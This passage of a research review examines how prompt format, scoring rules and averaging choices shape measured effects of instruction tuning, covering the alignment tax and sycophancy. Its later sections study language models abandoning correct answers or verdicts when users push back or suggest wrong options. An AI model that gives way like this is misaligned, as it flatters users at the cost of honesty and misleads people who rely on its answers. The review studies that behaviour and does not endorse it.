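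This is strong evidence that the template matters, because the weights were the same in both conditions. But it doesn't show what share of the diversity loss in tuned models comes from the template. For that, one would need the base model's diversity D as well:

$$D(B,\text{plain}) - D(T,\text{chat}) = \underbrace{[D(B,\text{plain}) - D(T,\text{plain})]}_{\text{change in weights}} + \underbrace{[D(T,\text{plain}) - D(T,\text{chat})]}_{\text{template}}$$

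Yun and colleagues measured only the second term, which is 0.19 in the story example. Their diversity results include no base models, so the template's share of the total loss is unknown. If the base model had scored 0.50 on those prompts, the total loss would be 0.31 and the template would account for about 60 percent of it. With a base score of 0.70, the template's share would be under 40 percent.

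A second experiment makes the template term somewhat harder to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.2-3B on the same instruction data, once in chat format and once in plain text. On the same story test, the chat-trained model scored 0.36 with its template and 0.47 without it, while the model trained on plain text scored 0.40 in plain text. Most of the extra variety therefore disappeared when both training and testing used plain text. It may have come from testing the chat-trained model outside its training format, which partly undoes the effect of tuning. The pattern was different on questions that people had typed into Google. The chat-trained model scored 0.50 with its template and 0.67 without it, and the model trained on plain text scored 0.72, so plain-text training kept all of the gain.

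### Benchmark scores with and without the template

Yun and colleagues also ran the chat-trained model on standard benchmarks. Two of the reversals in their results occur without any change to the model's weights or the baseline score.

| Benchmark | Base model | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.6% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.2% | 39.3% | 23.9% |
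| MMLU (knowledge) | 54.1% | 48.7% | 48.8% |

On HumanEval, instruction tuning lowers the score by 9 points with the chat template and raises it by 5 without it. On GSM8K, it raises the score by 13 points with the template and lowers it by 2 without it. Both benchmarks can therefore show either an alignment tax or a bonus, depending on the prompt format. On MMLU, instruction tuning lowers the score by about 5 points in both formats.

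The smaller figures are weak evidence, however. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 5-point gain is eight more problems solved, which could easily be chance. The 2-point loss on GSM8K is also within the range of noise. The effect of format on the tuned model's score is well established, at about 14 points on one benchmark and 15 on the other, in opposite directions. Yun and colleagues suggest that mathematics benefits from the format used in training, whereas a programming problem already contains enough structure, such as a function's name and description, and the template interferes.

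Askell and colleagues noticed in 2021 that formatting could matter more than the alignment method under study, which was either Anthropic's prompt of fourteen sample conversations or context distillation based on it. One of their tests was LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The official version has lowercase text, stray spaces before punctuation and split contractions such as "did n't". Cleaning up the text changed accuracy by much more than adding the alignment prompt did. The prompt lowered accuracy only slightly, and this comparison also included a change of format, because the researchers presented the prompted model with the passage as an assistant's draft of a story that a user had requested.

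The researchers had hoped that the alignment prompt would make the models less sensitive to the messy text, but it didn't narrow the gap between the versions. LAMBADA shows that plain text can itself be formatted in different ways, so an evaluator who uses plain text for both models still has to make choices that can change the results more than the effect under study does.

Their toxicity test had a similar problem. After completing a sentence, the prompted models often wrote the user's next message too, typically something like a thank-you. These polite additions lowered measured toxicity by more than the alignment methods did. Askell and colleagues prevented the models from writing the user's turn, because otherwise the alignment methods would have looked much more effective than they were.

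### A difference that kept its direction

Changing the format doesn't always reverse a result. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, compared base and tuned Qwen2.5 models at four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each of the 5,120 test pairs had one response that a reference preferred and one that it rejected. The score was the share of pairs in which the model gave the preferred response a higher average probability per token.

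The tuned model did better at every size in both formats. At 7 billion parameters, tuning raised agreement from 72.6 to 77.1 percent in plain text and from 73.2 to 77.8 percent in the chat template. At 3 billion, the gain was 3 points in plain text and 8 in the template. The format affected the strength of the preferences much more than it affected agreement. At 7 billion parameters, tuning widened the average gap in log-probability by 0.15 in plain text and 0.47 in the template. The plain-text gains for the two smallest models were within the margin of error, and Li gave no margins for the chat results.

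Two features of this test make a reversal unlikely. The models only had to assign probabilities to existing responses, so unreadable answers couldn't distort the base score. The Qwen2.5 base models can also already handle chat-like prompts, and the 7-billion-parameter base model's score differed by less than a point between formats. Repeating the test on Llama or Gemma, whose base models failed the chat-format test of cues, would be more informative. The calibration results are somewhat reassuring across a wider range of models, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning made calibration worse both with and without the template.

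### Testing each model in the format people use

A reasonable objection to testing in plain text is that almost everyone uses tuned models through a chat template, so their behavior in plain text may seem irrelevant and the test may be unfair to them. The 15-point drop on GSM8K shows that a tuned model can score much lower outside its own format. On this view, evaluators should test each model in the format that suits it.

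The objection is right for claims about an assistant's behavior. Someone who wants to know how often an assistant gives in to a wrong suggestion should test it in its chat template and doesn't need a base model. The July flip counts for the tuned models remain useful for this purpose. Showing that alignment training caused the behavior is harder, because it requires a base model that can perform the test's task.

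Testing each model in its own format solves that problem, but the measured difference then includes both the change in weights and the change of prompt, as in the equation for diversity. In the invented example with four accuracies, the 4-point gain between the models' better formats combined a 4-point loss in plain text with an 8-point gain from giving the tuned model its template. Reporting only the 4-point gain would be fair to someone choosing between the two models, but it would hide that tuning lowered accuracy on identical plain-text prompts.

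Askell and colleagues took a version of this approach on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They tested the untuned models with and without dialogue labels and reported the score from the format that did slightly better. This makes the comparison fairer to the untuned models, although choosing the higher of two scores also inflates their result slightly by chance.

Comparing both models in plain text comes closest to isolating the change in weights, provided that the tuned model can still do the task. The tuned models in the October study met this condition, giving enough correct plain-text answers to leave at least 93 usable questions for every pair. Comparing both models with the chat template measures only what someone would gain by replacing a base model with a tuned one in a chat application. For sycophancy, that is of little interest if the base model can't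 answer the questions.

Even when both models have a format they can handle, the choice of metric can determine whether tuning appears to reduce the problem or worsen it. On the 383 prompts in the October study, the Llama base model in plain text abandoned 77 percent of its correct answers, while the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint in chat format abandoned 63 percent, so by this measure tuning seems to have reduced the problem. Gupta and colleagues also measured how much the cue raised the probability of the wrong option, whether or not the answer changed. That probability rose by 31 points in the base model and 47 in the tuned one, so by this measure tuning made the problem worse. The two results are compatible if the base model was less sure of its original answers, because a smaller shift would then change them.

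## Scoring rules and the alignment tax

The choice of metric also matters for capability tests. Tuning changes how a model words its answers, so a scoring rule that is sensitive to wording can make a change in style look like a loss of ability.

### How an answer becomes a score

Suppose a test question is "Which planet is the largest?" and the options are (A) Saturn and (B) Jupiter. A tuned model would write "The largest planet is Jupiter," and the scoring rule determines whether that answer gets the point.

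| Scoring rule | What the evaluator checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the options | Is "Jupiter" a more probable answer than "Saturn"? | Probably right |
| First-token letter | Is "B" a more probable next token than "A"? | Could go either way |
| Strict matching | Is the written answer exactly "B"? | Wrong |
| Normalized matching | Does the written answer amount to B? | Right |

With the first two rules, the model doesn't write anything. To get an option's likelihood, the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Longer options tend to have lower totals, so many evaluators divide by the number of tokens |y|:

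$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Dividing an option's total log-probability by its number of tokens can change which option scores highest. A one-token option with a log-probability of −2 beats a three-token option with a total of −3, but loses after the division because the three-token option averages −1 per token.

First-token scoring takes little compute because it needs only one prediction per question. But the tuned model in the example is about to write "The", and it might give that word a probability of 97 percent, leaving 2 percent for "A" and 1 percent for "B". The evaluator would then record a wrong answer even though the model was about to give the right one.

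Bai and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022 when they tested for gender bias. They wanted to compare the probabilities of gendered words after phrases such as "The CEO was a", but their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the untuned ones to continue with a gendered word at all. They expected a comparison between such unlikely continuations to be mostly noise. When they reworded the sentences so that gendered words were natural continuations for both kinds of model, the large RLHF models had biases very similar to those of the untuned models. They expected later evaluations to rely more on text that models write themselves.

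The accuracies of two scoring rules can differ by at most the share of questions on which the rules disagree. Gupta and colleagues found agreement of 93 percent at best between base models' letter probabilities and their written answers. Even then, the two accuracies could differ by up to 7 points, more than many reported alignment taxes. The actual difference is usually smaller, because some disagreements are between two wrong answers and others cancel out.

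### The regressions in InstructGPT

The early data on the alignment tax come mainly from Ouyang and colleagues, who compared GPT-3 with several tuned versions. These are the scores of their largest models (175 billion parameters) on four of the tests. The last column is for a version of RLHF that they designed to reduce the drops in performance.

| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with base-training text |
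|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 0 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | 4 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passages that need arithmetic) | 0 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | 4 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 0 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | 15 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 0 | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
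| | 15 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The first two tests use F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the target answer and R is the share of the target's words that appear in the model's answer, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

In a sample item from DROP, the target answer is "25 to 44". If a model writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44.", recall is 1 because all three target words appear, but precision is 0.25 because the answer has twelve words. If the scorer counts every word, F1 is 0.40, so the model loses 60 percent of the credit because it answered in a full sentence.

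Penalties for wordy answers may explain part of the result on DROP. Without worked examples, the SFT model scores 11.7 points below GPT-3. With four examples, which also show how short the answers should be, it scores 0.6 points above GPT-3. A model that had lost the ability to do the task should not recover fully after four examples. But Ouyang and colleagues don't separate wordy answers from wrong ones, and the examples may have helped in other ways.

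Style is a less convincing explanation for the losses after RLHF. With examples in the prompt, the plain RLHF model is still 7.5 points behind GPT-3 on DROP and nearly 18 behind on SQuADv2. It also loses 3 to 4 points on HellaSwag, where it chooses among fixed continuations, so wordiness cannot lower its score.

To reduce these losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed the reinforcement learning with further training on text of the kind used in base training. This removed the SQuADv2 loss when the prompt contained examples, but left a loss of 4.5 points when it didn't. On HellaSwag, the loss became a gain. Human raters preferred the model's responses almost as much as before. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model they tested, this failed on DROP and SQuADv2 even at 100 times the penalty's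 usual strength.

The tax also grew with the length of training. When they trained that smaller model for twice as long, it started above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 but ended slightly below it. In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) describe a similar decline as they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on more and more instruction data, and they call it an alignment tax. Yet after all 326,154 examples, the tuned model still beat its base model on all nine benchmarks, including MMLU, where it scored 49.7 percent to the base model's 46.0. Their tax is a loss relative to an earlier point in fine-tuning, not relative to the base model.

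One InstructGPT test shows how much the scoring rule alone can change a result. TruthfulQA can be scored by the share of answers that are true or by the share that are both true and informative. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models worked examples and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The SFT model's answers were true 85 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for GPT-3. When answers also had to be informative, the SFT model scored 21 percent and GPT-3 scored 24 percent. Tuning therefore brings a 41-point gain under the first rule and a small loss under the second, though with 817 questions the loss could be chance. Neither rule is faulty, since "I have no comment" is truthful but doesn't help someone who wanted an answer.

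### Model size, worked examples and listed options

Bai and colleagues found that RLHF raised the scores of large models but not small ones. When the prompts included worked examples, however, the large models scored about the same before and after RLHF. This bonus may therefore come largely from understanding what the question asks for, which examples can also convey.

For multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, they also printed all the options in the prompt before asking for the answer. This tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones, so accuracy appeared to jump suddenly at a certain size. Since they used this format for both tuned and untuned models, it alone doesn't explain the effect of RLHF. But if tuning changes how well a model handles listed options, the format could still shift the size at which RLHF stops lowering scores and starts raising them.

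Their programming results are better evidence that model size matters. HumanEval runs the model's code against tests, so only whether the code works affects the score, not how the answer is worded. RLHF again lowered the scores of smaller models and raised those of larger ones. For the 52-billion-parameter models, Bai and colleagues tried ten decoding settings and kept the best for each model, because RLHF makes outputs less random and one setting might not suit both. The RLHF model scored higher however many attempts they allowed per problem. But the gains were modest, and the untuned model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a few code examples. Size may not be the whole explanation, since the human feedback was about responses from 52-billion-parameter models and so may have suited models of that size best.

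Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on 22 benchmark tasks. They report that its average performance fell after SFT and suggest an alignment tax, but their averages barely support this. SFT changed the score by −0.06 points with no worked examples, 0.00 with one, and +0.21 with several. They also copied GPT-J's scores from its original documentation but ran the tuned models themselves, so small differences in test software could account for all three results.

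### A collapse that was a change of wording

A much larger apparent loss was an artifact of strict matching. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) took a Qwen3.5-4B model that had undergone SFT on tasks involving company filings and trained it with a form of DPO that adds a term to keep the preferred responses probable, using eight random seeds. The baseline was the SFT checkpoint, so the differences reflect only the DPO stage.

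The evaluation had three tasks with 160 questions each. In the extraction task, the model had to give a company's ticker symbol, the section of the filing and its date. In the json task, it wrote a request to a software tool in a fixed data format. In the router task, it assigned a query to one of five categories by writing the category's label.

In a pilot run, extraction accuracy partway through training was 55.0 percent under strict matching. Of the 72 answers marked wrong, 69 had the right content but named the section differently, such as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Normalized matching accepted these answers, which raised accuracy to 98.1 percent. At the same stage in the eight main runs, accuracy averaged 61.6 percent with strict matching and 98.8 percent with normalized matching. The SFT checkpoint had scored 97.5 percent with normalized matching, so the apparent collapse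 came from the strict scoring rule, and accuracy had, if anything, improved slightly.

The normalization rule is narrow. It reduces the section name to its number and any letter after it, and the ticker and date still have to match. Yuan wrote the rule after seeing these failures, so readers might suspect it was designed to rescue the result, but Yuan finalized it before the main runs, six of which used new seeds.

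Strict matching may still be the right rule for some users. At the end of training, about 9 percent of extraction answers still had the right content in a different form, so strict matching would have scored the final model at about 88 percent instead of 97. If a company's software looks up sections by the exact text "Item 1", those answers will fail. These failures are a drawback of the training, though a small change to the software would prevent them. They aren't evidence that the model has become worse at finding information in a filing.

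The router's accuracy still falls after normalization. Partway through training, the model began to invent labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end, 10.6 percent of its answers had no valid label and 25.8 percent had a valid but wrong one. Even if an evaluator counted every invalid label as correct, accuracy would be 74.2 percent, compared with 93.75 percent before DPO, so most of the loss comes from choosing the wrong category.

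The length limit is also part of the scoring rule. Yuan allowed 16 tokens for router answers, which was safe because every valid label takes six tokens or fewer. But a reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so the same limit would cut it off before it reached the label. Its score could then fall to almost zero without any loss of ability. A fair test of such a model has to leave room for the working and then find the final answer in the output.

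### What an average leaves out

By the end of Yuan's training, accuracy had fallen by 0.55 points on extraction, 3.52 on json and 30.16 on router. The plain mean, 11.4 points, is far from the loss on any of the three tasks and depends heavily on which tasks are included. Extraction and json alone average a loss of 2.0 points, while json and router average 16.8. A developer who left out one task could describe the same model as either almost undamaged or badly damaged.

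When some tasks improve and others get worse, the choice of tasks can also determine whether the overall change is a gain or a loss. The InstructGPT results include four tests scored by plain accuracy: HellaSwag, WSC (what a pronoun refers to), RTE (whether a passage supports a conclusion) and SST (whether a film review is positive). The table gives the change from GPT-3 to the plain RLHF model, in percentage points.

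| Test | Questions | No worked examples | 15 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | −3.8 | −3.2 |
| WSC | 104 | −5.7 | −14.4 |
| RTE | 277 | +14.1 | +9.7 |
| SST | 872 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Plain mean | | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Mean weighted by number of questions | | −2.9 | −2.7 |

Without worked examples in the prompts, the unweighted mean shows a bonus of 1.7 points. Leaving out RTE turns this into a tax of 2.4 points. Adding worked examples gives a tax of 2.0 points, and weighting tasks by their number of questions gives a tax of 2.9 points because HellaSwag then dominates the result. None of these averages is the correct one, because each describes performance on a particular mixture of tasks, and few papers explain why the mixture they chose matters.

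A small test can account for most of a change in an unweighted mean. The Chain of Hindsight method, which trains a model on good and bad answers labeled as such, raised GPT-J's average over the 22 tasks by 0.35 points when prompts included no worked examples. The WSC score rose by 6.3 points, and without that task the average gain would be 0.07 points.

A more recent estimate also relies on averages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the base training of 6.9-billion-parameter models, then gave all the models the same SFT and DPO. They report that the added documents lowered average performance on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points, a drop they call minimal. Both models in each comparison had gone through post-training, so the drop reflects the change in base-training data, not the effect of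 post-training.

Results on individual benchmarks are less even. The model trained on the documents throughout base training lost 11 points on ARC-Easy, a science test, and 11 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but nothing on instruction-following. The model trained on them only in a late phase of base training lost 8 points on PIQA and gained 2 on school mathematics. The two versions trained on the documents late each lost 6 points on MMLU, although Tice and colleagues describe MMLU as largely unchanged. They had the resources for only one training run per version, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. They also note that the original data mixture had been tuned for several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores.

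Neither of these 2026 estimates applies to reasoning models. Tice and colleagues didn't use reasoning-focused training or reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and Yuan's tasks call for short, fixed answers. Yuan does cite a 2026 study of reasoning ability by Marco Pollanen, in which a Llama model was trained at different strengths of DPO. Versions that separated preferred from rejected responses more widely tended to do worse on logic tasks, with a correlation of −0.91. This suggests a real trade-off in that setting, but the model wasn't trained to reason at length, and one that was might respond differently.

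### Showing that a loss is small

A small test can miss a large loss, so the lack of a statistically significant difference in scores doesn't show that tuning did no harm. Many papers draw that conclusion anyway. In the earlier invented example, the tuned model was 4 points worse on 100 questions, with a standard error of about 7. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 7, so the result is not significant but is compatible with a large loss.

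To show that there is no important loss, a researcher has to reverse the burden of proof. The usual method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, δ, and then tests the assumption that the true difference is at least that large:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta$$

One test checks whether the data rule out a loss of δ or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a gain of δ or more. The two models count as equivalent if both tests succeed at the 5 percent level, which happens when the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ.

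Yuan chose a bound of 5 points before the main runs. For each task, Yuan calculated two intervals, one for variation between training runs and one for variation between questions. Both intervals had to lie within the bound, and at least seven of the eight runs had to show a change of no more than 5 points.

| Task | Change | Interval across runs | Interval across questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
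| Extraction | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Equivalent |
| Json | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Equivalence not shown |
| Router | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not equivalent |

The json results show how this differs from an ordinary significance test. The interval across runs lies entirely below zero, so the loss is statistically significant. It also lies entirely within the 5-point bound, so on that interval alone the models would count as equivalent. A loss can be real but too small to matter by the chosen standard. The task failed the equivalence test because the other interval extends to −5.31, past the bound. Five of the 160 questions accounted for 28 of the 45 answers lost across the eight runs, so a different set of questions could have given a noticeably different result.

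If two models both have a true accuracy of 60 percent and their errors are independent, a researcher needs about 1,600 questions for an 80 percent chance of showing that their accuracies are equivalent to within 5 points. Under those assumptions, WSC, with 104 questions, and RTE, with 277, are too small to show this except with unusual luck. Comparing the models question by question would usually require fewer questions.

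The verdict also depends on the bound, which Yuan acknowledges was a matter of judgment. Json would have passed with a bound of 6 points, and extraction would have failed with a bound of 2. The same difference in points can also matter more on some tasks than on others. On json, accuracy fell from 98.75 to 95.23 percent, which means the share of wrong answers almost quadrupled, from 1.25 to 4.77 percent. A 5-point bound is probably too generous for software that sends thousands of such requests a day.

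## Counting changed answers in tests of sycophancy

Testing more questions makes a flip rate more precise, but it doesn't show why the answers changed. A low flip rate can mean that the suggestion had little effect, or that the model strongly preferred its original answer. Post-training can change both, so a tuned model may flip less often than its base model even though the same suggestion has a larger effect on it.

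### Firmness and push

Suppose that a model correctly answers a multiple-choice question with option *a*, and a user suggests the wrong option *b*. An evaluator can read the model's probability for each option without the suggestion ($p_0$) and with it ($p_1$). Firmness is the log-odds of *a* over *b* before any pressure, and push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

$$\text{firmness} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{firmness} - \log\frac{p_1(a)}{p_1(b)}$$

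At a firmness of 1, the model gives its own answer about 2.7 times the probability of the suggested one. At a firmness of 3, the ratio is about 20. The suggested answer can't win unless it at least catches up:

$$\text{flip} \implies \text{push} \ge \text{firmness}$$

When a question has only two options, any push larger than the firmness flips the answer. With four options, a third may overtake both, though Yao and colleagues found that this is rare.

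In an invented example, a base model and its tuned version both get a two-option question right, and the user then makes the same suggestion to each.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Push | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Lead after the suggestion | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Probability of the correct answer, before | 73% | 95% |
| Probability of the correct answer, after | 38% | 62% |
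| Flip | Yes | No |

The suggestion moved the tuned model further than the base model, but only the base model changed its answer. Tuning therefore made the model less sycophantic as measured by changed answers, but more sycophantic as measured by how far the suggestion moved it. Both measurements work, but they measure different constructs, so the reversal is not an artifact.

Whether the tuned model moved further depends on the scale. In percentage points, it moved slightly less than the base model, by 33 points compared with 35. The same change in log-odds changes a probability less when that probability is close to 0 or 100 percent. For example, lowering the log-odds by 1 takes an answer from 50 to 27 percent, but from 99 only to 97. Measuring changes in probability therefore makes confident models look less suggestible than measuring changes in log-odds does.

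The same problem affects flip rates over many questions. Suppose a base model's firmness on five questions is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 4, and a suggestion has a push of 2 on each. Three answers flip, a rate of 60 percent. If tuning triples the firmness and doubles the push, only two answers flip. If tuning triples both, the same three answers flip as in the base model. The flip rate is unchanged even though the push is three times as large, because all the log-odds have grown by the same factor.

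### Model size and the scale of log-odds

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured firmness and push in 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, and the study averaged over both orders of the options. It kept a question only if the model preferred the correct option without pressure and could produce the answer at least once in 20 free attempts.

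They then added one of 13 kinds of pressure, which gave about 147,000 observations. Eight kinds supported the wrong answer, such as a user's stated belief, an expert's opinion or a bribe. The other five were controls that supported no answer, such as a user only mentioning that they were a professor. The controls flipped fewer than 1 percent of answers, while the other eight flipped 17 to 55 percent. So the flips came from support for a wrong answer, not from an extra sentence alone.

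The effect of instruction tuning depended on model size. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their tuned versions, using whichever kind of pressure made each model change its answer most often. The tuned version was more robust in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Above 7 billion parameters, the tuned models did consistently better, except for Qwen3-14B. Below that size, tuning sometimes raised the flip rate, typically by 42 points, and sometimes lowered it, typically by 9. Researchers could therefore easily conclude that instruction tuning causes sycophancy if they tested only small models, or that it prevents sycophancy if they tested only large ones.

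To find out why, the researchers split the difference between a tuned model and its base into two parts. If *L* is the lead that the correct answer still has under pressure, then

$$L_T - L_B = (\text{firmness}_T - \text{firmness}_B) - (\text{push}_T - \text{push}_B).$$

In the two-option example, the tuned model's lead is 1.0 higher because it gained 2.0 in firmness and lost 1.0 to the larger push.

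The researchers calculated both parts on questions that the base and tuned models both got right. Tuning reduced the flip rate on these from 23.3 to 16.3 percent. The table shows the median changes, first in log-odds and then after a correction for each model's scale.

| Change after tuning | Log-odds | Corrected for scale |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness | +10.75 | +1.10 |
| Push | +2.67 | −0.15 |

In the uncorrected numbers, tuned models appear more suggestible but also much firmer. But firmness varied 3.9 times as much from question to question in the tuned models, which suggests that tuning had scaled up their log-odds in general. De Marez and colleagues therefore divided each model's values by the standard deviation of its own firmness. After this correction, the difference in push almost vanished, with a 95 percent interval from −0.49 to +0.19, while the tuned models were still clearly firmer.

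Dividing firmness and push by the same number changes how one model's push compares with another's, but not which answers flip. The correction seems sensible for that comparison, although the standard deviation is an imperfect divisor because it would also grow if tuning made a model firmer only on easy questions. Even so, the uncorrected increase in push is poor evidence that tuning makes models easier to sway.

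In the smallest models, with up to 2 billion parameters, push rose by 0.91 even after the correction, while firmness rose only modestly, so the scale alone doesn't explain their extra flips. When the researchers simulated flip rates with the same average firmness and push for base and tuned models, about 80 percent of the interaction between size and tuning disappeared (interval 55 to 92 percent).

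A large median gain in firmness can still leave the flip rate almost unchanged, because only questions near the threshold can flip. When the user offered a bribe, tuning raised the correct answer's lead by a median of 7.19. Yet across 3,588 comparisons, it prevented 327 flips and caused 301, a net reduction of 26.

The paired comparisons cover only 87 distinct questions, and the 7-point average reduction in flips isn't reliable across models, because the direction of the change depends on model size. De Marez and colleagues also tested tuned models in chat format and base models in plain text, so their results don't separate the effect of training from that of the prompt format.

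### Suggestions before and after the answer

Yao and colleagues measured the same two quantities in their 13 checkpoints and also varied when the user spoke. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, including 1,140 questions from MMLU. In the single-turn test, the user made a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", before the question. In the two-turn test, the user replied after the model had answered. To compare models at equal firmness, the researchers sorted the questions each model knew into five groups by how firmly it held its answers.

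In the single-turn test, post-training made a model's typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy on MMLU changed by only a few points. Within each model, push was fairly similar across the five groups, so whether an answer flipped depended mostly on its lead. The tuned models flipped less than their base models, although their push was no smaller. This agrees with the results for the larger models that De Marez and colleagues tested, and with the fall in Llama's flip rate when both versions were tested in plain text.

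Firmness isn't always good, since a firm model also keeps its wrong answers when the user is right. De Marez and colleagues point out that training a model to be less overconfident could make it more sycophantic, because its correct answers would have a smaller lead over the alternatives and be easier to overturn.

Push, too, measures more than deference. Yao and colleagues included the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B. It produced at least half as much push as saying that a professor had chosen B, and in some models just as much, so much of the push came from mentioning the letter. In base models, the user's opinion added only about 1 to the effect of a bare mention. Post-training raised this to between 2 and 4 in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but hardly changed it in the Llama models. Still, some sources already produced more push than others in base models.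 In ten comparisons between suggestions, repeated across families and datasets, the same suggestion had the larger push in both the base and tuned models in 196 of 200 cases.

The tuned models changed 12 to 52 percent of their correct answers when "I think the answer is X" came before the question, and 61 to 100 percent in the two-turn test, where it came as a reply. Holding an answer firmly no longer made them much less likely to change it. OLMo 2 changed all of its most firmly held answers after each stage of post-training. The exception was Qwen2.5, whose tuned version changed only about a quarter of these answers, fewer than its base model did.

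The researchers also tried an objection that named no alternative: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They could not measure a push toward a suggested answer, so they counted how often the model abandoned its correct one. The base models did so on at most 20 percent of questions in nearly every firmness group, and almost never on their firmest answers. The tuned models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and 6 to 52 percent of their firmest. At equal firmness, the tuned models almost always abandoned their answers more often than their base models did.

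Yao and colleagues argue from these results that deference comes from base training, and that capitulation after an objection comes from post-training. If they are right, earlier papers disagreed largely because they had tested different behaviors. Perez and colleagues found that base models agreed with opinions in the prompt, while studies of conversations found that tuning made models give way more.

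The timing of the opinion can't explain why nostalgebraist and Perez disagreed about base models, since both used single-turn questions. After tuning, single-turn flips on factual questions fell, but Yang and colleagues found that agreement with opinions rose. Tuning may have made models firmer about facts than about opinions, in which case a larger push could produce both fewer flips on facts and more agreement on opinions, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure firmness.

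### Whether base models give way in conversation

The claim that capitulation comes from post-training depends on base models keeping their answers in the two-turn test. Yao and colleagues ran that test only in the chat template. They excluded the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, which left three base models. When they compared plain text with the chat template, they reported only firmness and push from the single-turn test, so their conclusion that the template neither creates nor removes sycophancy doesn't extend to the second turn.

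This is worrying because the chat template can hide sycophancy in base models, as it did in the July study by Gupta and colleagues. But Yao and colleagues made their format easier by starting the assistant's turn with "Answer:", so that a letter was a natural next token. Even Mistral, the base model that followed the format least well, wrote the letter it rated most probable on 89 percent of MMLU prompts in the single-turn chat test. The Llama base model also flipped about half of its answers when the user's reply named an alternative, so it was clearly processing the second turn to some extent. Still, a base model might keep its answer after a vague objection simply because it tends to repeat earlier text in the prompt.

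Other studies have found that base models often capitulate. When Yang and colleagues objected to correct answers, the Llama 3.1 base model abandoned 59.0 percent of them and the final Tülu 3 model 45.7 percent. For OLMo 3, the rate fell from 78.4 percent in the base model to 67.9 percent in the final release. Yao and colleagues tested the same Llama and Tülu models with a vague objection and found that the final model gave in more often than the base model. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues escalated their objections to include justifications and citations, used a language model to judge the written answers, and removed incoherent responses, which were most common in base models. Yao and colleagues also cite a study in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers after a bare objection.

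*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides the broadest evidence against their account, covering 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. Huang and Cai gave each model a short moral story, such as one about putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and asked whether the action was wrong or acceptable. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves and tested each story with both verdicts. The user then disagreed, asked a question such as "Are you sure?", or made a neutral remark. The prompts used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of a chat template.

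At the end of the first stage of base training, OLMo 3 dropped the verdict 46 percent of the time after a neutral remark that applied no pressure. Huang and Cai therefore used the neutral remark as a control, subtracting the rate after it from the rate after an objection. On this measure, an opposing opinion still raised the OLMo 3 base model's rate of changed verdicts by 54 points. In most lineages, models already capitulated before post-training. From base model to final release, the effect of an opposing opinion typically changed by 11 points, up in some lineages and down in others.

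Capitulation appeared at different stages of training in different models. In K2-Horizon, it was present at the first checkpoint the researchers measured. In Apertus, it stayed low through base training, and SFT then raised the effect of an opposing opinion from 10 to 27 points, much as Yao and colleagues would predict. In OLMo 3, the effect rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when the developers introduced instruction data. The OLMo 3 base model therefore capitulates before what its developers call post-training, but after training on similar data.

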